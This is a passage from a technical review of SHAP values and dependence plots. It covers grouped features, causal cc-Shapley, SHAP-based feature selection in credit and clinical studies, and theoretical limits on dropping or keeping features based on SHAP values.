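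Another option is to treat correlated features as one. In the model $5a - 5b + c$, grouping $a$ and $b$ gives them a joint SHAP value of $5a - 5b$, with a mean absolute value of about 0.56. The independent feature $c$ has a mean absolute value of 0.8 and ranks first, which matches its share of the variance. If the groups are independent of one another, interventional and conditional SHAP give the same group values, because the correlations that make the two methods differ are all within the groups.

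Correlated features can be grouped in several ways. Aas and colleagues compute SHAP values for single features, then add them up within clusters of dependent features. Filom and colleagues discuss treating each group as a single player. They also discuss Owen values, which still give each feature its own value but average only over orders in which the members of a group arrive together. The SHAP library has had a program for grouped features since version 0.48, released in June 2025.

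A group of features has no single value to plot on the horizontal axis of a dependence plot. In the example, an analyst could plot the group's SHAP value against $a - b$ and get a straight line, but in practice the right combination may be unknown. The analyst must also decide how strongly features have to be correlated to belong together. Grouping does not show which member of the group the model relies on, and that may change with retraining.

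### A breakfast that seems to prevent diabetes

None of these methods shows what causes the outcome. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, open with a patient who has a blood test for diabetes after eating breakfast against the doctor's instructions. They assume that the measured glucose level is

$$G = 85 + 0.4\,C + 40\,Y + U$$

where $C$ is the carbohydrate in the breakfast in grams, $Y$ is 1 for a patient with diabetes and 0 otherwise, and $U$ is random noise with a standard deviation of 10. In their example, 15% of patients have diabetes. Breakfast has an average of 60 grams of carbohydrate, and it has no connection with diabetes.

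A good model predicts $Y$ from $G$ and $C$. Suppose two patients both have a glucose level of 140. One had 30 grams of carbohydrate, so their expected level would be 97 without diabetes and 137 with it, and the probability of diabetes is over 99%. The other had 100 grams, so their expected level would be 125 without diabetes and 165 with it, and the probability is only about 2% because the large breakfast explains the high reading.

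The conditional SHAP value of breakfast is therefore about +0.19 for the patient who ate little and −0.30 for the patient who ate a lot. On a dependence plot, the dots for carbohydrate would slope downwards, and a reader could conclude that a large breakfast protects against diabetes. Interventional SHAP would not prevent this mistake, because the model's output falls when $C$ rises and $G$ stays the same. The model is right to use breakfast this way, and the plot shows this correctly, but the slope does not measure the effect of breakfast on diabetes.

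Martin and Haufe trace the pattern to collider bias. Breakfast and diabetes both raise glucose, so glucose is a collider, a variable with two causes. The two causes are unrelated among all patients, but among patients with the same glucose level, those who ate more are less likely to have diabetes. A feature that helps a prediction this way, by removing noise from another feature, is called a suppressor.

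Their remedy is to change how the other features enter the calculation. To measure the importance of $X_j$ when the features in $S$ are known, cc-Shapley compares

$$E[Y \mid X_j, do(S)] - E[Y \mid do(S)]$$

where $do(S)$ means that someone sets the features in $S$ by hand instead of observing them. Setting a patient's glucose to 140, for example with an injection, reveals nothing about breakfast or diabetes. Carbohydrate therefore gets a value of zero for every patient, and glucose gets credit for the more precise prediction that the breakfast record makes possible.

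Martin and Haufe found the same problem in an invented example with body mass index, average blood sugar and glucose. Ordinary Shapley values made a high body mass index appear to lower the risk of type 2 diabetes, and cc-Shapley reversed this. In real data on eight proteins, with PKA as the target, PKC had mixed or even negative Shapley values, although its association with PKA on its own was slightly positive. cc-Shapley preserved this positive association.

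The method requires a causal graph, a diagram of which variables cause which. For most real datasets, nobody knows this graph for certain. The method also assumes that no hidden variable influences several of the measured ones. Martin and Haufe fit two new models for every feature and every set of other features, so the computation grows as fast as it does for exact Shapley values.

Even with the right graph, a high cc-Shapley value does not mean that changing a feature would change the outcome. In the breakfast example, glucose has high values because diabetes raises glucose, so lowering a patient's glucose with an injection would not cure the diabetes.

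## How the plots are used to choose features for later analysis

Most analysts have more features than they can study closely, so they use SHAP dependence plots to pick the ones for a second-stage analysis, such as a regression, a simpler model or a statistical test. The plots also affect the form in which each feature enters that analysis, and the form can matter as much as the choice of features.

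### The usual procedure

1. Fit a flexible model, usually boosted trees or a random forest, to all the candidate features.
2. Compute SHAP values for held-out cases, which the model did not see in training.
3. Rank the features by mean absolute SHAP value.
4. Draw dependence plots for the leading features and read their shapes.
5. Keep some features and drop the rest.
6. Run the second-stage analysis on the features that remain.

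The plots describe the model, so they are of little use if the model predicts badly. Before reading their plots of the Hubble background, Clark and colleagues trained their forests on 80% of the exposures and tested them on the other 20%. The forests cut the typical error by 74% to 97%, depending on the filter, compared with always predicting a filter's median background. Judging by the SHAP values, only a few of the 23 features seemed to have a major effect.

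Held-out cases matter because a flexible model can memorise chance patterns in its training cases, and these patterns then affect the SHAP values for those cases. *Dynamic machine-learning model for early prediction of intraoperative hypotension*, a study of low blood pressure during surgery, divided the data into parts, trained a model without one part, computed SHAP values only for that part, and repeated this for each part. This solves only some of the problem, because a pure noise feature that the trees split on still gets nonzero SHAP values on new cases.

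Some analysts fix the number of features to keep in advance, while others plot accuracy against the number of features and stop where the curve flattens. In recursive elimination, a slower method, analysts drop the weakest feature, refit the model, recompute the SHAP values and repeat.

Recursive elimination can select different features than a single ranking does when features overlap. Suppose an outcome equals $t + 0.7c$, where $t$ and $c$ are independent and each has a standard normal distribution, and the dataset contains two identical copies of $t$. A model that divides its weight evenly between the copies gives each a mean absolute SHAP value of 0.40, against 0.56 for $c$. An analyst who used this ranking to keep one feature would choose $c$, although $t$ accounts for 67% of the variance and $c$ for only 33%. Recursive elimination removes one copy of $t$ first. After refitting, the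 other copy has a mean absolute SHAP value of 0.80 and outranks $c$.

### What the ranking hides

The mean absolute SHAP value averages over all cases, so a large effect on a few cases can look the same as a tiny effect on everyone. Take a yes-or-no feature that adds 3 to the prediction in the 2% of cases that have it and nothing in the others. Its average contribution is 0.06. If the feature has no interactions, its SHAP value is 3 − 0.06 = 2.94 for the cases that have it and −0.06 for the rest. The mean absolute SHAP value is

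$$0.02 \times 2.94 + 0.98 \times 0.06 \approx 0.118$$

Another feature raises half of all predictions by 0.12 and lowers the other half by the same amount, so its mean absolute SHAP value is 0.12 and the two features rank next to each other. If the model's output is in log-odds, the rare feature multiplies a person's odds by about 20, while the common one changes anyone's odds by only about 13% from the average.

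| | Rare feature | Common feature |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute SHAP value | 0.118 | 0.12 |
| Standard deviation of the SHAP values | 0.42 | 0.12 |
| Largest absolute SHAP value | 2.94 | 0.12 |

In the dependence plots, the rare feature has a few dots near 3 and a dense row just below zero, while the common feature has two rows close together. An analyst can also rank features by the standard deviation of their SHAP values, which gives more weight to large values. Neither the plots nor this ranking helps if the sample contains no cases with the rare feature. With 100 held-out cases, there is a 13% chance of this, and all the feature's dots would then lie at −0.06.

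Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, trained 25 copies of a reward model on different subsets of the same data. A reward model is a neural network that scores a chatbot's answers to match people's preferences, and developers use the scores to train chatbots. For each pair of answers, the researchers measured how much better the copies trained on that pair judged it than the other copies did. They then trained a small neural network to predict this gap from features of the answers and the users, and computed its SHAP values.

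In the PRISM dataset, one group of features marked answers that were not in English, contained personal information or broke a safety policy. The group's mean absolute SHAP value rounded to 0.00, against 0.45 for the identity of the chatbots that wrote the answers. But these features had large effects in the few pairs where they were present. For example, the copies were much worse at judging pairs with non-English answers if they had not seen such pairs in training.

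Verhoeven and colleagues concluded that the mean absolute SHAP value is inappropriate for features that are rarely active. They added a measure based on how a feature ranks within each pair of answers, but the feature group came last of twelve by that measure too. Any average over the whole dataset can hide a rare effect, so an analyst has to look at the cases where the feature is present.

### What the plots add to the ranking

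Dependence plots also suggest which terms the second stage needs. Consider the model

$$f(a, b, c, d) = 2a + b^2 + cd$$

where all four features are independent and have standard normal distributions. The mean absolute SHAP values of $a$ and $b$ are still 1.60 and 0.97, and those of $c$ and $d$ are 0.32 each. An analyst who has only this ranking might put the four features into a linear regression as they are. The regression would reproduce 57% of the variance in the model's output, all of it from $a$.

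The plot for $a$ is a straight line, so $a$ needs no change. The U shape for $b$ suggests a missing squared term, and the bow ties for $c$ and $d$ suggest a missing product term.

| Terms in the second-stage regression | Share of the model's variance reproduced |
|---|---|
| $a$, $b$, $c$, $d$ | 57% |
| the same, plus $b^2$ | 86% |
| the same, plus $b^2$ and $cd$ | 100% |

Real curves are rarely this simple. Analysts often fit an irregular bend with a spline, a smooth curve made of short polynomial pieces joined end to end. If the dots jump from one level to another, a cut-off may be enough.

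A cut-off is a poor choice when the plot shows a steady rise. If a normally distributed feature has a straight-line effect, splitting it at the median keeps only 64% of the variance it explained. Analysts also need to check that a jump in the plot is not a product of where the trees happened to split. Whatever form they choose for the feature, a second-stage model will seem to fit better than it should if it is fitted to the same data that suggested the form.

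*Unraveling immune-inflammation-aging network interactions*, a study of lasting nerve pain after shingles, includes dependence plots with shapes that a single number, such as a rank correlation, would miss. SHAP values for age rose steadily, and the rank correlation reported with the plot was 0.86. Calcium and two ratios of blood cell counts had U-shaped plots, with correlations of 0.11, 0.01 and −0.09.

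The bow ties for $c$ and $d$ do not show which features interact, so an analyst still needs coloured dots or SHAP interaction values. *Statistical and Machine Learning Approaches for Estimating Visitation to Natural Spaces* (2026) uses interaction values to analyse a model that predicts monthly visitor numbers at sites in the UK. The researchers took the 20 features with the highest mean absolute SHAP values and divided each one's contribution into a main effect and interactions. They note that some features may become important only in combination with related ones. Such a feature is useful in the second stage only if that stage also includes its partner and a term that combines them.

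Weak interactions are easy to misinterpret. *PHRBench* (2026) tested how language models respond to prompts that contain a false premise, and trained boosted trees on 24 properties of the prompt to predict whether a model would correct the premise and still reach the right answer. The trees' AUROC, the probability that they rank a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, was 0.847 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). Prompt length received 20.7% of the total SHAP credit. The largest interaction between two features was 0.020, and nearly all the others were below 0.01.

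Features can carry the same information without interacting, as the two identical thermometers do, so the weak interactions do not establish the researchers' interpretation that the features capture largely complementary information. Checking the correlations between features, or refitting the model without one of them, would be a better test for overlap.

### A regression on the model's own output

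Some researchers use the second stage to explain the first model. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *φ-Table*, build a regression table from a SHAP ranking in four steps:

1. Rank the features by mean absolute SHAP value and keep the top $k$.
2. Rescale these features and the model's predictions so that each has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
3. Fit a linear regression to the rescaled predictions. The recorded outcomes play no part.
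4. Report each feature's mean absolute SHAP value next to its coefficient, confidence interval and p-value.

The table comes with two checks. Fidelity is the share of the variance in the model's predictions that the regression reproduces:

$$\text{Fid} = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (\tilde z_i - \hat z_i)^2}{\sum_i (\tilde z_i - \bar z)^2}$$

Here $\tilde z_i$ is the rescaled prediction for case $i$, $\hat z_i$ is the regression's estimate of it, and $\bar z$ is the average of the rescaled predictions. The other check is stability, for which the researchers draw new samples from the explained cases, refit the regression on each and measure how much the coefficients change. A score of 1 means they do not change.

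Kim and colleagues prove that a feature can rank first by SHAP value and still have a coefficient of zero. Their example is a squared effect, like that of $b$ in $f = 2a + b^2$. For that model, the table would show coefficients of 0.82 for $a$ and 0 for $b$, with a fidelity of 0.67. A reader could tell that the regression had missed something about $b$, but would need the dependence plot to see what it was.

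One simulation used an outcome built from known effects, including two linear effects, a symmetrical curve and an interaction between two features. It also included a correlated proxy, a redundant mixture of features and pure noise. Over 100 repetitions, the table always showed the correct sign for the two linear features. On average, 56% of the selected features had no clear direction, and the table wrongly gave a direction to 7% of the features that had none.

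They also trained random forests on seven real datasets. The table gives averages over 20 repetitions:

| Dataset | Fidelity | Selected features with no clear direction | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power plant output | 0.98 | 0% | 0.99 |
| Air quality | 0.96 | 19% | 0.93 |
| Energy efficiency | 0.93 | 12% | 0.89 |
| California house prices | 0.80 | 12% | 0.64 |
| Airfoil noise | 0.64 | 0% | 0.92 |
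| Concrete strength | 0.61 | 2% | 0.89 |
| Bike rentals | 0.40 | 36% | 0.89 |

For the power plant, a few straight lines describe the forest almost perfectly, so an analyst would lose little by skipping the plots. The plots are most useful for bike rentals, where the regression leaves 60% of the variance unexplained and more than a third of the top features have no clear direction.

The house prices show that a regression can fit fairly well and still have unreliable coefficients. Correlated features are one possible cause. Another proof uses a model that adds two features with correlation $\rho$. The regression reproduces this model perfectly, but small disturbances in the data can grow by a factor of $1/(1-\rho)$ in the coefficients, which is 100 when the correlation is 0.99.

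The second stage here tests how the model's output depends on the features, and it captures only linear relationships. It provides no evidence about the real outcome. The analyst can make the p-values smaller just by running the model on more cases. Kim and colleagues describe the coefficients as summaries of the trained model and warn that the p-values do not account for the use of SHAP to select the features.

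### A simpler model with fewer features

Banks need credit models that they can explain to regulators, which gives them a reason to replace a large model with a small one. Schwartz, Wang and Fang (2025), in *Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring*, use SHAP to choose the features for the small model. They trained on LendingClub loans issued through July 2015 and tested on loans from August 2015 to December 2018. The data had 87 features, and about 20% of borrowers defaulted.

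In one study, researchers trained XGBoost, a popular boosted-tree program, on all 87 features and ranked them by SHAP value. They then trained an explainable boosting machine on the top features. This additive model learns one curve per feature, so a reader can see exactly how each one affects the prediction. It can also include terms for pairs of features. Using more than 10 features did not substantially improve the model, so the researchers could cut the number of features by 88.5%.

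Because correlated features can distort the ranking, Schwartz and colleagues checked the correlations among the top 25. In each highly correlated pair, they removed the lower-ranked feature unless it was in the top 10, and continued until 20 features were left. They kept the whole top 10 because removing one of those features often made the predictions worse. The table gives the AUROC on the later loans:

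| Model | All 87 features | Top 20 by SHAP | 20 after the correlation check |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 0.6687 | 0.6641 | 0.6658 |
| Explainable boosting machine | 0.6744 | 0.6720 | 0.6725 |

Both models lost very little predictive performance when they went from 87 features to 20. The second stage tests refit reliance, because the researchers trained new models without the dropped features and compared their predictions with real defaults. Testing on a later period makes this realistic. The researchers removed the 67 features together, so the test doesn't show whether each of the remaining 20 is necessary. It also doesn't show that the original XGBoost model ignored the 67.

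It is harder to tell whether the correlation check helps. The AUROC was 0.0017 higher with the check for XGBoost and 0.0005 higher for the explainable boosting machine, but these are single results without error bars, so the differences could be due to chance. The check also can't recover a group of correlated features if their importance is split so finely that none of them reaches the top 25.

It is also unclear how much SHAP contributed. The explainable boosting machine's own importance scores put the same ten features at the top, in a slightly different order. Ranking features by the coefficients of a logistic regression gave nine of the ten. That regression had an AUROC of 0.6653 with all the features, less than 0.01 below the best model. When simple and complex models perform this similarly, most sensible rankings would probably work. Schwartz and colleagues do not compare their 20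 features with 20 chosen by another method.

They also decided that interactions could be left out. Adding as many as nine pairs of features improved the F1 score, which balances missed defaults against false alarms, by at most 0.4%. This is a good argument for leaving the pairs out.

Their other argument is weaker. The interaction term for loan amount and income seemed to show that people with high incomes and small loans were more likely to default than people with low incomes and large loans. But an interaction term only corrects the two main effects. Suppose a high income and a small loan each lower the log-odds of default by 1, and the interaction term adds 0.3 for borrowers with both. Those borrowers would have a high value on the interaction plot, although their total of −1.7 could be the lowest of any borrower.

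### Tests against patients' outcomes

Some medical researchers take cut-offs from dependence plots and then compare the patients on either side. Zhang, Saad and colleagues (2026) did this for hypoglycaemia (dangerously low blood sugar) in *Development and validation of an interpretable machine learning model*, using data on 1,498 adults with type 1 diabetes in five Chinese hospitals. Their random forest predicted which patients would have an episode during their stay, with an AUROC of 0.831 on 450 held-out patients.

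The three features with the highest SHAP values were haemoglobin, potassium and sodium. All three had U-shaped dependence plots, with the lowest predicted risk in the middle. The researchers used these plots and spline regressions to define a "normal" range for each test. They then counted each patient's abnormal results and fitted a logistic regression to the actual episodes, adjusting for age, years with diabetes, earlier episodes and variation in blood sugar.

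If the U-shapes were right, patients with more abnormal results should have had more episodes. They had fewer:

| Abnormal results | Patients | Patients with an episode |
|---|---|---|
| None | 194 | 55.7% |
| One | 216 | 51.9% |
| Two or more | 40 | 42.5% |

The differences were not statistically significant. Patients with two or more abnormal results had an odds ratio of 0.58 (confidence interval 0.27 to 1.27) compared with patients who had none. The regression tests refit reliance, which is whether a new model of the outcome improves when it includes the abnormal results. It showed no clear improvement, and the trend was in the opposite direction from the plots.

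Zhang and colleagues attribute the trend to closer monitoring. Staff may watch patients with abnormal results more carefully and give them less insulin, which would prevent episodes. This could explain the table, but not why the plots differ from it. The forest learned from patients in the same hospitals, so closer monitoring should have flattened or reversed its U-shapes as well.

The number of held-out patients with an episode is also inconsistent, at 170 in one table, 198 in another, and 237 in the one above. Until someone resolves this, the study can't confirm or refute the U-shapes.

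The paper recommends correcting abnormal sodium and potassium levels to prevent hypoglycaemia. This would work only if the abnormal levels contribute to hypoglycaemia, which neither the plots nor the regression tested. One of the paper's triage tables also assigns routine monitoring to patients with no abnormal results, the group with the most hypoglycaemic episodes.

Some studies use the plots this way but choose the features without SHAP. Zeng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting early neurological deterioration in acute branch atheromatous disease without reperfusion therapy*, wanted a bedside score for stroke patients whose condition might worsen within a week. Of their 369 patients, 66 got worse. They used a lasso to choose five features, including the size of the damaged area and systolic blood pressure, and trained XGBoost on those five.

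The researchers then used SHAP to help turn the model into a score from 0 to 20, with each feature's points set by the size of its SHAP contribution. They chose the cut-offs by looking at where the dependence plots changed and by using the Youden index, which finds the value that best separates the two groups of patients. They then rounded the cut-offs to numbers that doctors could remember.

Because the lasso came first, it may have discarded features with U-shaped effects before anyone could see their plots. The score is a new model of the outcome, and testing it on other patients would again test refit reliance, this time for the five features together. Only 19 patients in the validation set worsened, so such a test could detect only large differences.

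*Multi‐Omics Integration Identifies a Five‐Gene Metabolic Signature With Experimental Validation*, a study of kidney cancer, uses SHAP to select genes between two Cox regression steps. Cox regression models the logarithm of the death rate as a weighted sum of features. The researchers first tested each gene in its own Cox regression and kept those associated with survival. They then narrowed the set by recursive elimination based on SHAP values, and fitted a final Cox regression with several genes.

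The final regression tests whether the genes the refitted model relies on are associated with patients' survival. The researchers also checked the resulting risk groups in an independent dataset, which gives stronger evidence than a test on the original patients. But like the lasso, the first step could remove a gene with a U-shaped effect. It could also remove a gene that matters only in combination with others. SHAP plots of the final model could not reveal either loss.

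### Comparisons with other selection methods

These studies don't show whether SHAP chooses better features than methods that need less computation. *Strategic inputs* (2025) compares a Shapley-based method called ShapG with permutation importance, which ranks features by how much the model's accuracy depends on them. The researchers kept the top 80% of features on ten datasets and retrained the models.

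On the five classification datasets, the models stayed accurate with features chosen by either method. On the five regression datasets, including house prices and diamond prices, they stayed accurate with features chosen by permutation importance but lost much more accuracy with those chosen by ShapG, possibly because permutation importance uses the outcomes and ordinary SHAP values don't. The test was mild, since it removed only a fifth of the features, and the result for ShapG may not apply to a ranking by mean absolute SHAP value.

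*SelectArena* (Schäfer, Matus and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger comparison, but it does not include SHAP. It tested 15 selection methods on 71 real datasets. For each dataset, every method selected feature sets of five different sizes, and the study trained five types of model on each set. With three repetitions, this came to 79,875 runs. The accuracy part compares refitted models, so, like the credit study, it concerns refit reliance.

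Schäfer and colleagues also measured how much each method's choices changed when they resampled the data, and how well it rejected columns of random numbers that they had added. No method was best at everything:

- Importance scores from a random forest and from a single decision tree were among the best for prediction, as were the lasso and the elastic net.
- The F-test, which scores each feature separately by its simple relationship with the outcome, was among the fastest and most stable methods and among the best at rejecting noise.
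- Methods that search through combinations by adding or removing features were slow and unstable, and predicted poorly.

The random forest's scores are the closest of the 15 to a SHAP ranking, because they also come from a fitted tree model. Unlike a SHAP ranking, they use the outcomes, adding up how much each feature's splits improve the fit to the training data. Their good results are encouraging for feature selection with tree models in general, but can't show what SHAP would add.

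The F-test is a useful comparison for dependence plots drawn to find curved effects, because it looks for straight-line relationships or differences in averages and so misses symmetrical U-shapes. Schäfer and colleagues still found it the most balanced choice across their criteria, which suggests that features with perfectly symmetrical U-shaped effects were uncommon in the 71 datasets, or that other features made up for them. An analyst who cares only about prediction may therefore gain little from reading the plots, but one who wants to describe the shape of each effect will need them or something similar.

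## Whether SHAP values justify dropping or keeping a feature

Analysts often drop a feature because its SHAP values are all close to zero, or keep one because its SHAP values are large, without running any of the tests in the last section. Either decision can be wrong, even for one fixed model with exact SHAP values and unlimited data.

### A flat plot for a feature that the model uses

Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, studied whether a feature can be dropped in the clearest case, where its interventional SHAP value is exactly zero for every data point. They count a feature as safe to drop if any two data points in a given set that agree on all the other features get the same output. This is a lack of output reliance within that set.

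Zero SHAP values are not enough to justify dropping a feature. In one example, a model has two features and all the data lie on a ring. Points on the ring with the same value of feature 2 can have different outputs, so the model depends on feature 1. But the SHAP value of feature 1 is zero at every point of the ring. Its dependence plot is a flat line and its mean absolute SHAP value is zero, so most analysts would drop it.

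Interventional SHAP also runs the function on combinations of feature values that never occur, which here lie in the hole of the ring and in the corners around it. Changing the outputs there doesn't change any real prediction, so Bhattacharjee and colleagues could choose them to cancel the effect of feature 1 in the SHAP formula.

A smaller example works in the same way and is easy to check by hand. Let $a$ be 0, 1 or 2 and let $b$ be 0 or 1. Only four of the six combinations occur in the data, all equally often:

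| | $a = 0$ | $a = 1$ | $a = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $b = 0$ | 0 | 1 | 4 (never occurs) |
| $b = 1$ | 4 (never occurs) | 1 | 0 |

In the data, the output is 1 when $a = 1$ and 0 otherwise. Knowing $b$ doesn't help predict the output, because half of the cases have an output of 1 whichever value $b$ has.

The average output is 0.5. Suppose $a = 0$ and $b = 0$. If $a$ comes first, interventional SHAP averages the outputs 0 and 4, so the expected output rises from 0.5 to 2, a change of +1.5. If $b$ comes first, the expected output is $\frac14(0) + \frac12(1) + \frac14(4) = 1.5$, and adding $a$ then lowers it to 0, a change of −1.5. The SHAP value of $a$ is the average of these two changes, which is zero. For $a = 1$ the changes are +0.5 and −0.5, and the remaining cases follow by symmetry.

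The SHAP values must add up to the output minus 0.5, so that whole difference is attributed to $b$. An analyst who kept only features with nonzero SHAP values would keep $b$, which carries no information about the predictions, and drop $a$, which determines them.

The dependence plot for $b$ does contain a warning that $b$ must interact with another feature, because there are dots at both −0.5 and +0.5 at each value of $b$. Here that feature can only be $a$. With 50 features, the analyst would not know which one it was.

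Bhattacharjee and colleagues found their examples with a computer search. SHAP values are linear in the function's outputs, so on a grid of feature values, requiring zero SHAP values wherever there are data gives a set of linear equations. The program finds the solution in which the outputs of two cells with the same value of feature 2 differ most. Besides the ring, it found examples on a 3 × 3 grid with data in four cells and on a 4 × 4 grid with data in eight.

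These functions were deliberately constructed. Nothing in an ordinary training algorithm favors an exact cancellation, and the paper doesn't estimate how often partial cancellations occur.

### Checking the places without data

The ring example fails if the analyst also looks at SHAP values off the ring. In the small example, the SHAP value of $a$ is 2 at both of the combinations that never occur. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove the general result that a feature's SHAP value is zero at every point of the extended support if and only if the function doesn't depend on the feature anywhere in the extended support, which includes all the real cases.

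With two features, the proof takes a few lines. Suppose the SHAP value of $a$ is zero for every combination of $a$ and $b$. Multiplying the formula by 2 and rearranging gives

$$f(a, b) = v(\{b\}) + v(\varnothing) - v(\{a\})$$

Averaging both sides over all values of $b$, with $a$ held fixed, turns the left side into $v(\{a\})$ and the right side into a constant minus $v(\{a\})$. So $v(\{a\})$ is half that constant for every value of $a$, and the equation then makes $f$ depend only on $b$. In the small example, the averaging step fails because the equation holds for the four real combinations but not for the other two. The proof for more features needs tools from Lie algebra, a branch of mathematics that studies operations whose order matters.

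Real SHAP values are rarely exactly zero, so Bhattacharjee and colleagues also give a version for small ones. It requires one change to the usual procedure:

1. Shuffle each column of the data table separately, so that each feature keeps its values but loses its connection to the others.
2. Compute SHAP values for the rows of the shuffled table, with the same table as background data.
3. Average the absolute SHAP values of each feature.

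This needs no change to the SHAP software. In the small example, the mean absolute SHAP value of $a$ rises from 0 to 0.75, while that of $b$ stays at 0.5, so $a$ now ranks first.

Suppose the model's outputs lie between 0 and 1, there are $d$ features, and a feature's mean absolute SHAP value on the extended distribution is at most $\varepsilon$. Then there is a function $g$ that doesn't use the feature and stays close to the model:

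$$E\bigl[(f(X) - g(X))^2\bigr] < d^2 \varepsilon$$

For KernelSHAP, the bound has an extra term for finite-sample error. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove the bound directly for KernelSHAP, so it holds however well KernelSHAP approximates the exact Shapley values.

### How weak the guarantee is

With ten features and $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the bound allows a squared error of 0.1, or a typical error of about 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1. Always predicting the average, without using any feature, gives a squared error of at most 0.25, because a quantity between 0 and 1 has a variance of at most 0.25. The bound therefore gives no information once $\varepsilon$ reaches 0.0025 with ten features, or about 0.00003 with the 87 features of the LendingClub data.

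Most of the weakness comes from one step in the proof. The proof shows that the squared error is at most $d^2$ times the feature's mean squared SHAP value. It then replaces the squares with absolute values, which is valid because the SHAP values lie between −1 and 1, but makes the bound much looser when they are small. If every SHAP value of a feature is 0.001 or −0.001, the bound for ten features is 0.0001 with mean squares and 0.1 with mean absolute values. An analyst who wants to use the guarantee should therefore compute mean squares. The mean-square bound also holds for outputs in log-odds, since only the replacement step requires outputs between 0 and 1.

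The factor $d^2$ cannot be made smaller in general. For example, a model might output the product of ten independent features, each equal to 1 or −1 with equal probability. Each feature's SHAP value is then a tenth of the output, so its mean square is 0.01. If any one feature is removed, the best guess is always 0, which has a squared error of 1, or $d^2 = 100$ times that mean square.

The guarantee also bounds the average difference between $g$ and the model over shuffled cases. If the features are strongly correlated, real cases may be only a small part of these, so the difference on real cases could be much larger than the bound. Shuffling can also make a feature look more important than it is. For example, the earlier rule that adds 10 when two correlated features differ by more than 2 would affect many shuffled cases but almost no real ones.

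Bhattacharjee and colleagues do not recommend their procedure as a first choice for removing features, and say that better methods exist. They want to make the existing practice of dropping features based on SHAP values sounder. For a fixed model, an analyst can also test a feature by setting it to one constant value in every real case and running the model again. If no prediction changes, the model can do without the feature on those cases. In the small example, setting $a$ to 1 changes half of the predictions.

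### Large SHAP values for noise

Because SHAP values ignore the outcomes, a feature that the model has fitted to noise can even get more credit than a useful one.

Suppose an analyst fits a linear regression to 1,000 cases, with 50 features of pure noise and one real feature whose true slope is 0.05. Every feature has a standard deviation of 1, and so does the random part of the outcome. The estimated slopes of the noise features vary around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.03, and the largest of the 50 in absolute value is typically about 0.08. The noise feature with that slope has a mean absolute SHAP value of about 0.06, so it ranks above the real feature, whose value is about 0.04 if its slope is estimated correctly.

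On new cases, the noise feature's SHAP values are just as large, but the feature slightly increases the expected squared error, by about 0.006.

There is reason to expect such errors to stay small in a well-fitted model. Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2025), in *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures*, argue that training tends to filter out features that add no information, so the fitted model relies mainly on the informative ones. They support this with experiments on boosted trees, random forests, neural networks and other models. The noise slopes in the example are small, and they matter only because the real effect is small too. The analyst can't tell from SHAP values alone whether errors are small relative to the real effect, and needs to compare with the outcomes to find out.

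### Credit for redundant features

A feature can also have a large value because it overlaps with a useful one. Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023), in *Feature Importance*, examined this for a global Shapley importance in which $v(S)$ measures how well the best possible model with only the features in $S$ predicts the outcome. They compare it with LOCO, short for "leave out covariates", which is the increase in expected squared error when one feature is missing from the full set:

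$$\psi_{\text{LOCO}}(j) = E\bigl[(Y - \mu_{-j}(X))^2\bigr] - E\bigl[(Y - \mu(X))^2\bigr]$$

Here $\mu$ is the best prediction from all the features and $\mu_{-j}$ the best prediction without feature $j$. Their test case is the model

$$Y = \beta X_1 + \gamma X_2 + \dots + \gamma X_d + \text{noise}$$

in which every feature has a variance of 1, and the question is how important $X_1$ is:

| Formula | Features | LOCO for $X_1$ | Shapley importance of $X_1$ |
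|---|---|---|---|
| Only $X_1$ matters ($\gamma = 0$) | independent | $\beta^2$ | $\beta^2$ |
| Only $X_1$ matters ($\gamma = 0$) | identical | 0 | $\beta^2/d$ |
| $X_1$ plays no part ($\beta = 0$) | independent | 0 | 0 |
| $X_1$ plays no part ($\beta = 0$) | identical | 0 | $\gamma^2(d-1)^2/d$ |

In the last row, $X_1$ gets a large importance although the formula doesn't contain it. With ten features and $\gamma = 1$, it gets 8.1. Verdinelli and Wasserman give this entry as $\gamma^2 d^2$, which would be 100. That is too large, because the features together explain a variance of only 81, and ten identical features must each get a tenth of it. Their conclusion is the same with either number.

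The last row is a weaker objection than it looks, because if all the features are identical, $Y$ is equally well described by a formula that uses only $X_1$, and no data could show which formula is true. Reyero Lobo and colleagues avoid this difficulty by assuming that no feature is an exact function of the others. In their example, the outcome depends on one feature, and a second feature has a correlation of 0.6 with it. They estimated importances with SAGE, the loss-based Shapley measure from the first section, using boosted trees on 10,000 cases and repeating the experiment 100 times. The second feature had clearly nonzero importance. By the formula, its share is half of $0.6^2$, or 18%, although a model that already has the first feature gains nothing from it.

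Reyero Lobo and colleagues propose that any importance measure should, at minimum, give a feature zero exactly when it adds no information about the outcome beyond the other features. This requirement is close to refit reliance for an ideal model. Shapley importance does not meet it, and they add that keeping the highest-ranked features gives no control over how many of the choices are wrong.

This argument applies most directly to SAGE and conditional SHAP. Interventional SHAP credits redundant features only if the fitted model uses them, as the thermometer model does.

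Whether to drop a feature that overlaps with another depends on the analyst's aim. Someone who needs the smallest set of features for a new model has no use for duplicates, but someone looking for causes may want to keep several correlated candidates, since the model may rely on the wrong one. Reyero Lobo and colleagues make a similar point with house prices, where the number of rooms and the floor area overlap. Lowering the importance of both makes sense if the aim is to measure what each adds on its own, but not if the aim is to list good predictors.

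LOCO has the opposite problem, since it gives zero to both identical thermometers. Verdinelli and Wasserman still prefer it because a LOCO value is easy to interpret, while a Shapley value averages over many smaller models that predict badly and nobody would use. They recommend dividing LOCO by the part of the feature's variance that the other features can't predict. In a linear model, this gives the squared coefficient.

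### When an irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one

Xuanxiang Huang and Joao Marques-Silva have made a more radical criticism in a series of papers. For a single prediction, they call a set of features *sufficient* if fixing those features at their current values guarantees that prediction, whatever values the other features take. A feature is *relevant* if it belongs to at least one sufficient set that would stop being sufficient if any feature were removed, and *irrelevant* if it belongs to no such set.

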